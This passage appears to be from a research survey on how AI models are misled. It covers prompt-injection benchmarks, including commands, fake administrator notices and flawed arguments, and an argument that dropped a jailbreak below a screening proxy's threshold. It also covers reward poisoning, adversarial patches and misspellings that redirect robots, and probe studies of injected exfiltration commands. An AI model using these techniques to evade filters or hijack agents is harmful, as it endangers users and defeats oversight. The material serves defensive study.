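| Synonyms | 9.1% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| Rephrased sentence | 8.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Irrelevant background | 67.4% | 79.3% | 77.9% | 47.5% | 54.9% |
| Third party's opinion | 57.5% | 79.5% | 79.4% | 57.6% | 54.7% |
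| Flawed argument | 77.2% | 89.0% | 89.1% | 81.6% | 81.3% |
| Direct command | 92.0% | 78.8% | 78.4% | 76.5% | 79.7% |
| False notice from an administrator | 86.1% | 72.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| Command inside an option | 21.1% | 28.7% | 29.4% | 28.9% | 39.1% |
| Reordered options | 2.4% | 6.2% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Reordered evidence | 72.0% | 30.4% | 28.6% | 20.6% | 20.0% |
| Near-miss options | 8.3% | 54.3% | 51.2% | 20.3% | 13.8% |
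| All methods | 46.3% | 46.4% | 46.0% | 39.4% | 42.0% |

Rewording and reordering options did little harm. The 72.0% for reordered evidence comes from only 25 questions. A direct command overturned 92.0% of Jev's correct decisions, a familiar weakness to prompt injection. Flawed arguments overturned 77.2%, which is more surprising because they contain no commands. In one case, a bank customer asks how many disposable virtual cards he can make per day, and Jev has to pick what a direct answer must provide. It picks "limit" with full confidence. When the text also includes an argument that the number of cards depends on the account balance, Jev picks "balance" with a confidence of at least 0.96.

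A keyword filter for commands would flag only 17 of the 536 flawed arguments, and the others worked just as often. Some of the arguments might also fool a hurried person, but the benchmark includes no people for comparison.

In a sample of 465 pairings of a question with a method, the first proposal succeeded 13.1% of the time, and the full search raised that to 43.2%. Successful arguments and commands took a median of 24 queries, which is a single batch, while successful character edits took a median of 578. A limit on queries would therefore stop many character edits but few arguments.

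### Two pairs with and without extra RL

Eight other typed decision models, all trained without RL, lost between 34.0% and 51.7% of their correct decisions to the edits found on Jev. Jev lost 46.3%, which is within this range even though the search targeted Jev, so it may be somewhat more robust than the others. But the models differ in too many ways to attribute this to RL.

The first matched pair is two versions of Decider-2b, a small open model. The later version had 384 more steps of RL on live browser tasks, partly to improve calibration. On the 4,380 edits that count for both versions, the success rate was 45.7% for each. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, and the success rate changed by no more than 0.4 points in any family of edits.

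In the second pair, the later version of StartLux has learned to reason and, through further RL, to make better decisions. It writes out its reasoning only when no answer reaches a probability of 60%. Attacks succeeded 2.6 points more often against this version than against the earlier one (interval 1.1 to 4.0). The whole increase came from hijacking edits, which succeeded 7.5 points more often.

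Because each pair shares a developer and a starting model, differences in size and design cannot explain the results. For Decider-2b, this is good evidence that one stage of RL did not change how one set of edits affected the model. It is weaker evidence about RL in general, partly because that stage hardly changed the model. Accuracy on the unedited questions went from 80.2% to 79.5%. A longer stage, or one with a reward for resisting misleading text, could have a different effect.

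The StartLux result doesn't distinguish the effect of reasoning from the effect of RL, because the later version has both. Reasoning doesn't always make injections more effective, since attacks on Kimi K2 worked slightly less often when the model reasoned.

The confidence intervals also leave out variation between training runs. They account for the choice of questions, but each version comes from a single run. If the developers repeated the RL stage with a different random seed, the result might differ by more than the interval suggests. Two pairs of small models, with one run each, are not enough to settle whether RL makes transformers easier or harder to mislead.

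### A confidence threshold under attack

A service that uses a typed decision model can act automatically on confident answers and send the rest to a person. Hu and colleagues tested this setup with a confidence threshold of 0.8 on questions with options or levels that Jev had answered correctly and confidently. Without an attack, 99.4% of the answers stayed above the threshold, and none of those was wrong.

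Suppose that 1,000 attacked requests arrive:

1. The confidence stays at 0.8 or above for 58.7% of them, so the service acts on 587 answers and sends 413 to a person.
2. Of the 587 answers, 23.5% are wrong, which makes 138.
3. So 13.8% of all attacked requests end in a wrong automatic action.

The attack causes wrong actions and also leaves people to handle 413 cases that the service would otherwise have settled by itself. A threshold of 0.99 reduces wrong actions to about 3% of attacked requests, but a person then has to handle 62% of those requests.

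These figures average over strong and weak methods, and a real attacker would choose a strong one. With the direct command, 42.1% of answers pass the threshold and 98.1% of those are wrong, so about 41% of requests end in a wrong action. With flawed arguments, about 27% do. The search also stopped once a decision was clearly wrong, without trying to make Jev confident in it, so an attacker who aimed for high confidence could probably cause more wrong actions.

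Extra RL didn't reduce the share of wrong actions here either. It was 21.9% for the earlier Decider-2b and 22.0% for the later one, and it rose from 17.9% to 20.6% for StartLux. Another test used Agentgateway, an open-source proxy that can use Jev to screen requests to language models. A flawed argument lowered a jailbreak's risk score from 2.5 to 1.8, below the rejection threshold of 2, and the request got through in all three trials.

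### Reasoning models and misleading images

Several teams have further trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that answers questions about images, to reason at length, often with RL. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared five of these versions with the original, and also compared a similar pair from the newer Qwen3-VL family. They added a distractor, visible information that was true but irrelevant to the question, to each of 506 images. People checked every image to make sure the right answer had not changed.

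| Model | Original images | With distractor | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, no added reasoning | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| MMR1 | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 |
| MM-Eureka | 81.6% | 71.9% | 9.7 |
| R1-OneVision | 71.9% | 61.3% | 10.7 |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1% | 66.0% | 11.1 |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2% | 69.4% | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, no added reasoning | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |

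All six reasoning models lost more accuracy to distractors than the models they came from. But when Sun and colleagues degraded the same images with noise, blur and similar effects, the reasoning models kept slightly more of their accuracy on average than the originals did, so they were not generally worse at processing images. The distractors were particularly harmful, much as text that looked useful harmed language models more than random text did.

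Qwen3-VL Thinking mentioned the distractor in 67.7% of its wrong answers and 32.2% of its correct ones, which suggests that the distractor contributed to the mistakes. The difference doesn't prove this, however, because the model may have written more about everything when it was wrong.

Some of the gaps are small. MMR1 lost only 1.8 points more than the original model, or about nine images, and it still scored higher with distractors present. But the model trained for reasoning lost more in all six pairs, which is unlikely to be luck. The cause is less clear because the developers variously used examples of written reasoning, outputs from stronger models, and RL. The comparison therefore only tests training for reasoning as a whole.

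Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at RL in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*. They first tested five RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL on simple visual questions, such as how many chairs are in a picture or which way a cat is looking. Putting a false caption before the question or a false statement at the start of the model's reasoning substantially lowered accuracy. An uninformative caption changed accuracy little and a correct one raised it, so the models were reacting to the content of the captions.

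The models did not reliably check those claims against the image. A remark that the caption might be wrong raised accuracy when the caption was false but lowered it when the caption was true. A false caption also did not make the models much more cautious. When Zhao and colleagues added "I'm not sure" as an answer, the models chose it for between 0.3% and 9.9% of questions with a false caption, compared with 0.6% to 8.1% without one.

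Their results are also relevant to confidence thresholds. They paired each question on which a model withstood the false caption with questions on which it did not, and measured how often the model had been more certain about the first before it saw any caption. The figure ranged from 49% to 71% across models, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Zhao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL with RL themselves and tested it at intervals. Accuracy rose under every kind of misleading text as training went on, but it remained much lower on questions with false captions than on questions without them. To close this gap, they added a caption or an opening line of reasoning to 40% of the training questions. Half of these additions were true and half false, because with only false ones the model could have learned to distrust every caption. The resulting model did almost as well with false captions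 as without. It improved less when its own reasoning began with a falsehood, possibly because models tend strongly to continue a line of reasoning once it has begun.

As training raised the models' accuracy, their written reasoning agreed less often with their final answers. Rewarding the model only when a correct answer also matched its reasoning restored the agreement. But when Zhao and colleagues combined this reward with the misleading examples, training tended to collapse into a shortcut in which the model followed the true captions.

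Random starts made a large difference in these experiments, sometimes larger than the choice of training data. This directly supports the worry about the Decider-2b and StartLux pairs, where each version comes from one run.

### Resistance that does not survive transfer

The strongest apparent case for RL comes from image classifiers. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained convolutional networks with ordinary supervised learning and with RL. In supervised training, the network sees the correct label and adjusts its probabilities towards it. In the RL version, the network picks a label and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise, and half of the time it picks at random to explore. They also combined each method with adversarial training. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs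 in ten categories.

| Test | Supervised | RL | Supervised, adversarial training | RL, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.7% | 88.5% | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| Standard gradient attack | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
| Stronger gradient attack | 15.4% | 16.7% | 24.9% | 36.3% |
| Random search without gradients | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Images made to fool the supervised network | 5.8% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |

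The standard attack repeatedly calculates which small change to the image would most increase the network's error and takes a step in that direction. On the supervised network, successive steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). On the RL network, the similarity was about −0.2, so successive steps partly cancelled out. The calculated error also changed less with each step.

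Under this attack, RL raised accuracy from 5% to 56%, but nearly all of the advantage disappears in the other tests. Images that fool the supervised network also fool the RL network, which gets only 8.3% of them right. RL made the weak spots harder to find with gradients but left most of them in place, and an attacker can find them using another network. Only RL combined with adversarial training held up better across the tests. The supervised network trained for 100 passes through the data and the RL network for 2,000, so the random exploration may not fully explain the results.

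Zou and colleagues did not test transformers, and there is reason to expect differences. Li, Domico and colleagues (2023), in *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, found that images made to fool other networks fooled an image transformer much less often than they fooled convolutional networks. On one dataset, the transformer scored 0.30 on a scale of susceptibility to such images, and the convolutional networks averaged 0.96. (They also tested "hybrid" models, but by this they meant combinations of transformers and convolutional networks, without RL.)

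The classifier results suggest another reason for caution about JevAdvBench. The benchmark tested its matched pairs only with edits that the search had found on Jev, so every attack on them was transferred, and RL did little to protect the classifiers against transferred attacks. A separate search against each version might have shown that one was harder to attack directly. Even then, the difference would be of little use to a company whose attackers can practise on another model.

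### False rewards in the context

RL can also take place inside a transformer's context. The model's weights stay fixed, and it gets better at a task by reading a record of its own actions and the rewards that followed. To do this, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer first learns, through supervised training on many different tasks, to predict the best action from a record of actions and rewards. It then starts each new task with an empty record and uses the incoming rewards to work out what to do.

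Anyone who can falsify the rewards can therefore mislead it, without touching its weights or its training. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, studied this mainly with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between several options with unknown average payouts. In their main test there were five options and 500 choices. They measured total regret, the shortfall from always choosing the best option:

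regret = Σₕ [μ* − μ(aₕ)]

where μ* is the average payout of the best option and μ(aₕ) that of the option chosen at step h. The attacker could change the reward that the agent saw on 40% of the steps, but the true payouts determined the regret.

Suppose the best option has an average reward of 0.9 and the next best has 0.6. The attacker subtracts 1 from the best option's reward whenever it can, which is 40% of the times the agent chooses it. The agent then observes an average of 0.9 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.5 for the best option, less than the 0.6 for the second. An agent that relies on these averages settles on the second option and loses 0.3 per step, or up to 150 over 500 steps.

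An agent that looked at individual rewards could notice that the best option appeared to give around 0.9 on most steps and around −0.1 on the rest. If the agent knows that no option's true average reward is negative, it can infer that the low values are false. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained the transformer to make this kind of inference. It played many bandit problems against attackers that were learning at the same time, and they taught it to predict the truly best option from the falsified record.

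The experiments used a fixed attacker, which always adds the same amount to the reward of a given option, and an adaptive attacker, a transformer that adjusts its attack based on the agent's past actions. The table shows average regret, where lower is better. Thompson sampling is a standard method that chooses options in proportion to how likely they are to be the best. The trimmed method discards the highest and lowest rewards of each option to protect against false ones.

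| Agent | No attack | Random changes | Fixed attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no adversarial training | 12.1 | 37.3 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Transformer trained against fixed attackers | 13.8 | 39.7 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Transformer trained against adaptive attackers | 21.3 | 41.4 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.1 | 34.1 | 106.3 | 90.2 |
| Trimmed method | 15.8 | 32.0 | 88.4 | 85.1 |

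Training against fixed attackers cut the regret they caused from 61.6 to 22.8 and barely worsened the agent's performance when there was no attack. Most of the benefit vanished against an adaptive attacker. Regret was then 88.1 with the training and 97.9 without it, which are hardly distinguishable given margins of error of about 20 points either way. Training against adaptive attackers reduced that regret to 37.1, but made the agent perform worse against fixed attackers and when there was no attack. KataGo's defences were similarly weak against new attacks.

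Random changes within the same budget did more damage to the transformer trained against fixed attackers (39.7) than a learned attacker did (22.8), so the learned attacker can't have found the worst case.

The effect was similar in a small grid world with two goals, one worth twice as much as the other. The original transformer's average reward fell from 306.8 to 143.5 under an attack trained against it. The adversarially trained transformer averaged 242.2 under an attack trained against adversarially trained transformers. Without any attack, it averaged 267.4, 13% less than the original.

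The method also needs a teacher that supplies the best action in every training task, which is easy to arrange in a bandit problem but rarely possible elsewhere. In a separate set of runs, Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced the best action with the second best in 30% of the training steps. Regret rose from 24.2 to 41.2 under the fixed attack and from 13.0 to 25.9 without an attack.

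## Experiments on robots controlled by vision-language-action models

When a hybrid system controls a robot, its misreadings can affect how the robot moves. A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives camera images, an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove" and often the positions of the robot's joints. It returns one movement or a short series of them. For a single arm, a movement is usually seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA produces these numbers as tokens, while π0 generates continuous values. The robot moves, the cameras take new images, and the model runs again with the same instruction. OpenVLA plans one movement at a time. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) ran another VLA, GR00T-N1, with plans of 40 movements.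 The robot made 8 of these movements before the model ran again on new images.

### How an early error grows

Developers train VLAs mostly on recorded demonstrations. If a robot's hand lands slightly to the left of a bowl it is meant to reach, the next image may show a situation that no demonstration covered, and the model has to continue from there.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues derive a limit on how far such errors can carry the robot. Let δₖ be the distance, after k decisions, between the robot's actual state and its state under a reference controller that does the task correctly. Let εₖ be the difference between the model's movement and the one the reference controller would choose in the same state. Then

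δₖ₊₁ ≤ α δₖ + L εₖ

where L is the most that a difference in movement can shift the next state, and α is the most that an existing gap can grow in one step. Starting from δ₀ = 0, this gives

δ_K ≤ L Σₖ α^(K−1−k) εₖ

with k running from 0 to K − 1. Suppose α is 1.1 and the task takes 20 decisions. An error in the first decision then has a weight of 1.1^19, about 6.1, and the same error in the last has a weight of 1. This is a worst case, because α treats the controller's reactions as if they always widened the gap, whereas a good controller often narrows it.

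The same feedback makes it harder for an attacker to cause a particular outcome. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies altered images that make a robot do a different task. Earlier attacks of this kind used images recorded during a successful run of that task, but the attacked robot soon left the recorded path. Updating the attack using the states that the robot actually reached raised its success rate on one model from 43.6% to 58.4%. Concentrating the attack on the point where the robot got stuck raised the rate to 89.2%.

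### A patch in the camera's view

Most of these studies use LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks in four suites, one of which has longer tasks than the others. The pixel attacks on game-playing agents require access to the image inside the system, but an attacker with a printed patch only has to put it where the camera can see it.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) made patches that look like ordinary pictures, using only the movements that the model returned. The patches cut OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO from 76.5% to 14.0%. The success rate of π0-FAST, a version of π0 that produces tokens, fell from 85.5% to zero. Each patch took about 200,000 queries to make.

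A harmless patch lowered OpenVLA's success rate to 60.5%, so about 16 of the 62.5 percentage points lost under attack may come from having any unfamiliar picture in view. Studies that don't test a harmless patch probably overstate the effect of their attacks.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who sees only the start of a run and has partial access to the model's internals. After 30 frames, the attacker settles on a patch and keeps it unchanged for the rest of the run. Under this attack, OpenVLA failed in 81.0% of runs on LIBERO, but this figure includes runs that would have failed anyway. The failure rate without an attack is also uncertain. OpenVLA failed in 12.0% of the long tasks under an older attack that the team tested for comparison, whereas Han and colleagues measured a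 failure rate of 46.3% with no attack.

In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had full access to an OpenVLA model trained on one LIBERO suite. They argue that a VLA must find the robot's arm in the image before it can plan a path to an object, and they made a patch that the model mistakes for the arm. The patch raised the failure rate from 16.0% to 100%. A plain picture of an arm raised it to 66.2% and random noise to 26.8%, which supports their explanation for this model.

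### A textured sphere

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used a sphere instead of a flat patch to attack two VLAs, π0 and RDT. The sphere had a radius of 3 cm and a specially designed surface pattern. They tested the attack on 13 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. They chose these tasks from 50 because the models usually did well on them. The easy version of each task has a clear table, and the hard version adds random lighting, materials and irrelevant objects.

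The attacker could see the models' outputs but not their weights. Over about a week, a search adjusted the pattern to make tasks fail, push the arm off its path and make it change direction abruptly. Yang and colleagues then kept the pattern fixed and put the sphere at random places in the workspace.

Yang and colleagues report that average success fell by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points. The relative losses are much larger. The averages in the table come from the 13 individual task results and differ from Yang and colleagues' own averages by up to 2.4 points, but the falls match.

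| Model | Tasks | Success without sphere | Success with sphere | Fall in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT | Easy | 59.5% | 27.2% | 32.3 | 54% |
| RDT | Hard | 33.2% | 2.0% | 31.2 | 94% |
| π0 | Easy | 76.7% | 36.8% | 39.9 | 52% |
| π0 | Hard | 35.7% | 1.8% | 33.8 | 95% |

The models rarely succeeded on the hard tasks even without the attack, so the drops in percentage points don't show how much more damaging the attack was on those tasks.

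Yang and colleagues do not report testing a plain sphere, but they did a roughly comparable experiment with spheres whose patterns were designed for only one of the three aims. The weakest of these lowered success by 7.7 to 11.6 points. If a plain sphere does no more harm than that, most of the effect comes from the pattern rather than the presence of a sphere on the table.

The sphere's effect also depended on how many of the robot's three cameras could see it. Success fell by 14.3 to 18.6 points when one camera could see it and by 24.7 to 31.2 points when two could. An attacker who can't control how many cameras see the sphere would therefore reduce success by less than the headline figures.

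### Making the robot do another task

To make a robot fail, an attacker needs to cause only one serious mistake. To make it do a specific wrong task, such as putting a bowl on a plate instead of the stove, the attacker has to make it reach for, grasp, carry and release the bowl in the right order.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues made robots carry out an attacker's task by changing the wording of the user's instruction. The altered instruction had to read like the original and could not mention the attacker's task. For example, misspelling "stove" made the robot move the bowl to the plate instead. The changes averaged about three characters. An attack counted as successful only if the robot completed the attacker's task and failed the user's. The test included only cases in which the robot could do both tasks when told to directly. Across nine VLAs, they found an instruction that worked in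 82.8% to 97.5% of these cases.

These rates measure how often a search succeeds, not how often one altered instruction works. The team searched separately for each scene, then confirmed the result in a single run from the same starting position. An attacker who can't test instructions in the victim's exact scene would succeed less often.

Ye and colleagues' patches had to work in new layouts. When the attacker had full access to the model, the patches made the robot do the attacker's task in 50.6% of runs on average across five models. Patches of random noise never made it do so. When the attacker could instead slightly alter every pixel of every image, the rate was 75.9%.

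| Attacker controls | Study | Access | Model and tasks | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Han and colleagues | Outputs only | OpenVLA, LIBERO | 76.5% succeed | 14.0% succeed |
| Patch | Han and colleagues | Outputs only | π0-FAST, LIBERO | 85.5% succeed | 0% succeed |
| Patch | Wang and colleagues | Some internals | OpenVLA, LIBERO | About 76% succeed in other studies | 19.0% succeed |
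| Patch | Fu and colleagues | Full | OpenVLA, one LIBERO suite | 84.0% succeed | 0% succeed |
| Object | Yang and colleagues | Outputs only | π0, RoboTwin (easy) | 76.7% succeed | 36.8% succeed |
| Wording | Puthumanaillam and colleagues | Queries and trial runs | π0.5, LIBERO | 94.2% succeed | 97.5% of eligible cases redirected |
| Wording | Puthumanaillam and colleagues | Queries and trial runs | VLA-0, LIBERO | 94.7% succeed | 82.8% of eligible cases redirected |
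| Patch | Ye and colleagues | Full | Five models, LIBERO | 0% redirected by random noise | 50.6% redirected |

### Transfer between models

Fu and colleagues tested their patch on 11 models that they had not used to make it. The table shows the average failure rate for each family of models.

| In the camera's view | Three other OpenVLA models | Four UniVLA models | Four CronusVLA models |
|---|---|---|---|
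| Nothing added | 28.7% | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 33.5% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| Picture of an arm | 44.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Best older attack | 96.2% | 18.4% | 12.7% |
| Fu and colleagues' patch | 99.9% | 73.6% | 21.1% |

The patch transfers well to UniVLA, which the older attacks hardly affected, but it raises CronusVLA's failure rate by only about 13 percentage points. Fu and colleagues describe the weakness as common to VLAs, but the CronusVLA results suggest that some models are much less vulnerable.

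Other patches transfer less well. Han and colleagues tested UPA-RFAS, an attack designed to transfer, on π0-FAST. The model failed in 26.0% of runs with the attack patch and 20.8% with a harmless one. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) found that three patch attacks, including UPA-RFAS and the one by Fu and colleagues, also lower success on other task suites.

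Redirection seems to transfer worst between models. Ye and colleagues moved their patches from one model to a variant that does not reason in writing and also receives the robot's joint positions. The robot then did the attacker's task in at most 12.0% of runs. Yang and colleagues designed the sphere's pattern on π0 and RDT together, and Puthumanaillam and colleagues searched for altered instructions on each model separately, so neither experiment shows whether the attack transfers to a new model.

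### Changes with no attacker

Ordinary changes can lower success rates as much as an attack. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied seven features of the LIBERO tasks one at a time. The table shows success rates for four of the ten models they tested.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
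| Camera position | 1.1% | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% |
| Wording | 26.8% | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| Background | 25.3% | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 31.6% | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is debatable for the camera, since some variants put it twice as far away or move it a long way around the scene. But a person could still do the task from those images, and a robot in a home or workshop will not always have its camera in the same place.

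A camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the arm, and moving the other camera does not change its view. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore hides the wrist view when testing robustness to camera position. Otherwise, a good score may only mean that the model can manage without the other camera.

More varied training also helps. After Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with such changes, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with moved cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with altered starting poses.

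Newer models do better overall, but their results vary by type of change. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success with altered starting poses, but 60.9% with moved cameras and 58.4% with changed layouts. Its total of 87.8% looks too high, because given the number of variants of each kind that *DIVA* (2026) lists, the total could not exceed about 83% even with a perfect score on noise. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) shows nearly the opposite pattern, with 82.1% on layout, 69.7% on camera position and 66.0% on starting pose. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model whose separate planner handles reworded instructions, but its success falls to 9.8% when the camera moves.

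### What the models do with the instruction

OpenVLA-OFT's high score with reworded instructions could mean that it interprets them correctly or that it hardly uses them. To find out, Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. Success barely changed on the suite that varies the objects, and it fell much only on the long tasks. The researchers also asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object.

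The cause may be the same as in the coin game. If a scene almost always appears with the same task in training, a model can score perfectly there by doing the task that usually goes with the scene. The models also handled extra objects on the table better than a moved target, which suggests that several had learned where to reach rather than what to look for.

But VLAs don't always ignore the instruction. When Puthumanaillam and colleagues directly told OpenVLA-OFT to do another task that was possible in the same scene, it succeeded 94.8% of the time. This conflicts with Fei and colleagues' result for the same type of model, perhaps because the two teams chose different replacement tasks. A misspelling also could not redirect a model that ignored its instruction. Most likely, models use the instruction when their training made it necessary and otherwise rely on the scene.

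### From simulation to real robots

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether simulated results carry over to real robots. They designed the sphere's pattern in a simulator, then tested a printed copy with a real two-armed robot. On five tasks, the sphere reduced RDT's success rate from 43.2% to 17.6% and π0's from 60.2% to 28.4%. These drops are about 82% as large as those on the same easy tasks in simulation, but both models were also less successful on the real robot without the sphere. Relative to their success without the sphere, RDT's rate fell by 59% on the real robot and 54% in simulation, and π0's fell by 53% and 51%, so the attack was proportionally at least as effective on the real robot.

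In the other physical tests, the attack did not simply move from a simulator to a robot:

- Wang and colleagues mounted a printed patch facing an overhead camera. OpenVLA's success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition.
- Ye and colleagues adjusted their patch for the real camera's angle and colours. A robot told to pick up a toy bee picked up a watch in 8 of 15 trials. An older attack managed 4 of 15, a difference that could easily be chance.
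- Puthumanaillam and colleagues searched for altered instructions on the robot itself. The original tasks' success collapsed, but this shows only that such instructions exist for real robots, not that instructions found in simulation would work on them.
- Han and colleagues showed a robot arm freezing when a printed patch came into view and resuming when they removed it. This was a demonstration without a success rate.

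Physical attacks on VLAs therefore work, at least when the attacker can prepare for the particular robot and scene. The percentages from simulation are less reliable, partly because the robots' ordinary performance differs so much. Fei and colleagues' results suggest that a model that succeeds 95% of the time in LIBERO may have learned that simulator's fixed camera and layouts. All of the physical tests took place in arranged workspaces. They counted unfinished or redirected tasks, so they provide little evidence of how often an attacked robot would hurt someone or break something.

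## Measurements inside the network of how context is misread

The robot studies used the robots' behaviour to infer what the models had learned. Anyone with a model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes while producing an output. For every token, each layer of a transformer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that later layers use. Companies keep these numbers private for closed models such as GPT-5, so outside researchers can study only the behaviour of those models and take internal measurements from open-weight models.

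### Reading who is speaking

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to detect one property of the input. To tell several roles apart, it computes a score for each role r from the hidden state h and converts the scores into probabilities:

s_r = w_r · h + b_r

P(r | h) = exp(s_r) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Training sets the weights w_r and b_r and leaves the model unchanged. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about the property, but not that the model uses it.

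In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye and colleagues trained probes to identify role tags from a model's hidden states. In ordinary conversations, text under user tags also sounds like a user, so a probe could learn the style instead of the tag. The researchers therefore put each of 250 passages of web text under five different tags: system, user, the model's own reasoning, its reply and tool output. The words were the same under every tag, so the probe could only learn how the tags change the hidden states.

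They then applied the probe to gpt-oss-20b as it read a conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the probe classed the model's earlier reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% without any tags and 85% with the whole conversation under user tags. In that last case, the probe gave only a 2% probability that the same text came from the user. The probe was therefore responding to style, even though it had learned from tags alone.

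The result also held for user messages in four models. Ye and colleagues moved the users' messages in 200 conversations from user tags to tool tags, which creates the same mismatch as an indirect prompt injection.

| Model | Reads as user, under user tags | Reads as user, under tool tags | Reads as tool output, under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
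| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags shift the reading in the right direction, but only slightly. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model can't distinguish text that sounds like a role from text that has that role. The probe results support a weaker claim, that style and tags move the hidden state in overlapping directions. A model could still encode the tags separately in directions the probe doesn't measure.

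Position in the text has a similar effect. When Ye and colleagues placed gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt 100 tokens into a text, under correct system tags, it read as system text with a probability of about 5%, while untagged text at the start did so with a probability close to 100%. This may help explain why models sometimes obey a user over the developer even when no attacker is involved. On 160 prompts with conflicting developer and user instructions, the balance between the system and user readings predicted which instruction the model would follow, better than chance but far from perfectly.

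### Do the readings drive behaviour?

Ye and colleagues tested whether the probe's readings were related to attack success in 1,000 trials in which gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page. Each page contained the same hidden command to send out a private file, inside one of 212 frames. Some frames attributed the command to the user, some to a tool, and some gave no source. The probe measured how strongly the model represented the command itself as user text. Attacks succeeded in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest readings and 70% in the group with the highest.

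Frames that name the user might be better attacks for some other reason, but a regression that controls for the source named in the frame still found that a reading ten percentage points higher went with about 1.8 times the odds of success. This remains a correlation, because frames that name the same source can differ in other ways, such as how clearly they separate the command from the rest of the page.

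Ye and colleagues also had another model reword forged text that imitates a trusted source, keeping the argument but removing the imitated style. On gpt-oss-20b, the average role reading, which is the probability that the text came from the imitated source, fell from 79% to 29%. Across the six models they attacked, including closed ones, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Style therefore affects whether the attack works. But rewording changes many things inside a network at once, so the experiment can't show that the lower role reading caused the drop in attack success.

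A more direct test changes the hidden states and leaves the text alone. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) does this by steering, which means adding or subtracting a fixed vector in the hidden states, while the model reads a tool's output. Steering along the direction that separates user text from tool text changed how often injections succeeded on gpt-oss-20b, but not on Qwen3-30B. What worked on Qwen3-30B was a different direction, found by comparing cases where the model followed an injected instruction with cases where it did not.

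The readings differed between the two models as well. On gpt-oss-20b, successful attacks read as more user-like than failed ones at all 12 layers that Russinovich examined, although the injected text usually read as more tool-like than the genuine text beside it. On Qwen3-30B, the reading did not predict success. Yet this is one of the models in which Ye and colleagues found that user messages still read as user text under tool tags. The misreading can evidently be present in a model without deciding whether attacks succeed. (Steering along one direction could also miss an effect that is spread over several, so the result for Qwen3-30B doesn't rule out every version of the role account.)

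Russinovich gives another example of a signal that looks causal but isn't. One direction cleanly separated attacks in examples he had not used to fit it, but steering along it left the attack success rate at about 30%. He concludes that this direction encodes the outcome of the model's decision rather than its cause.

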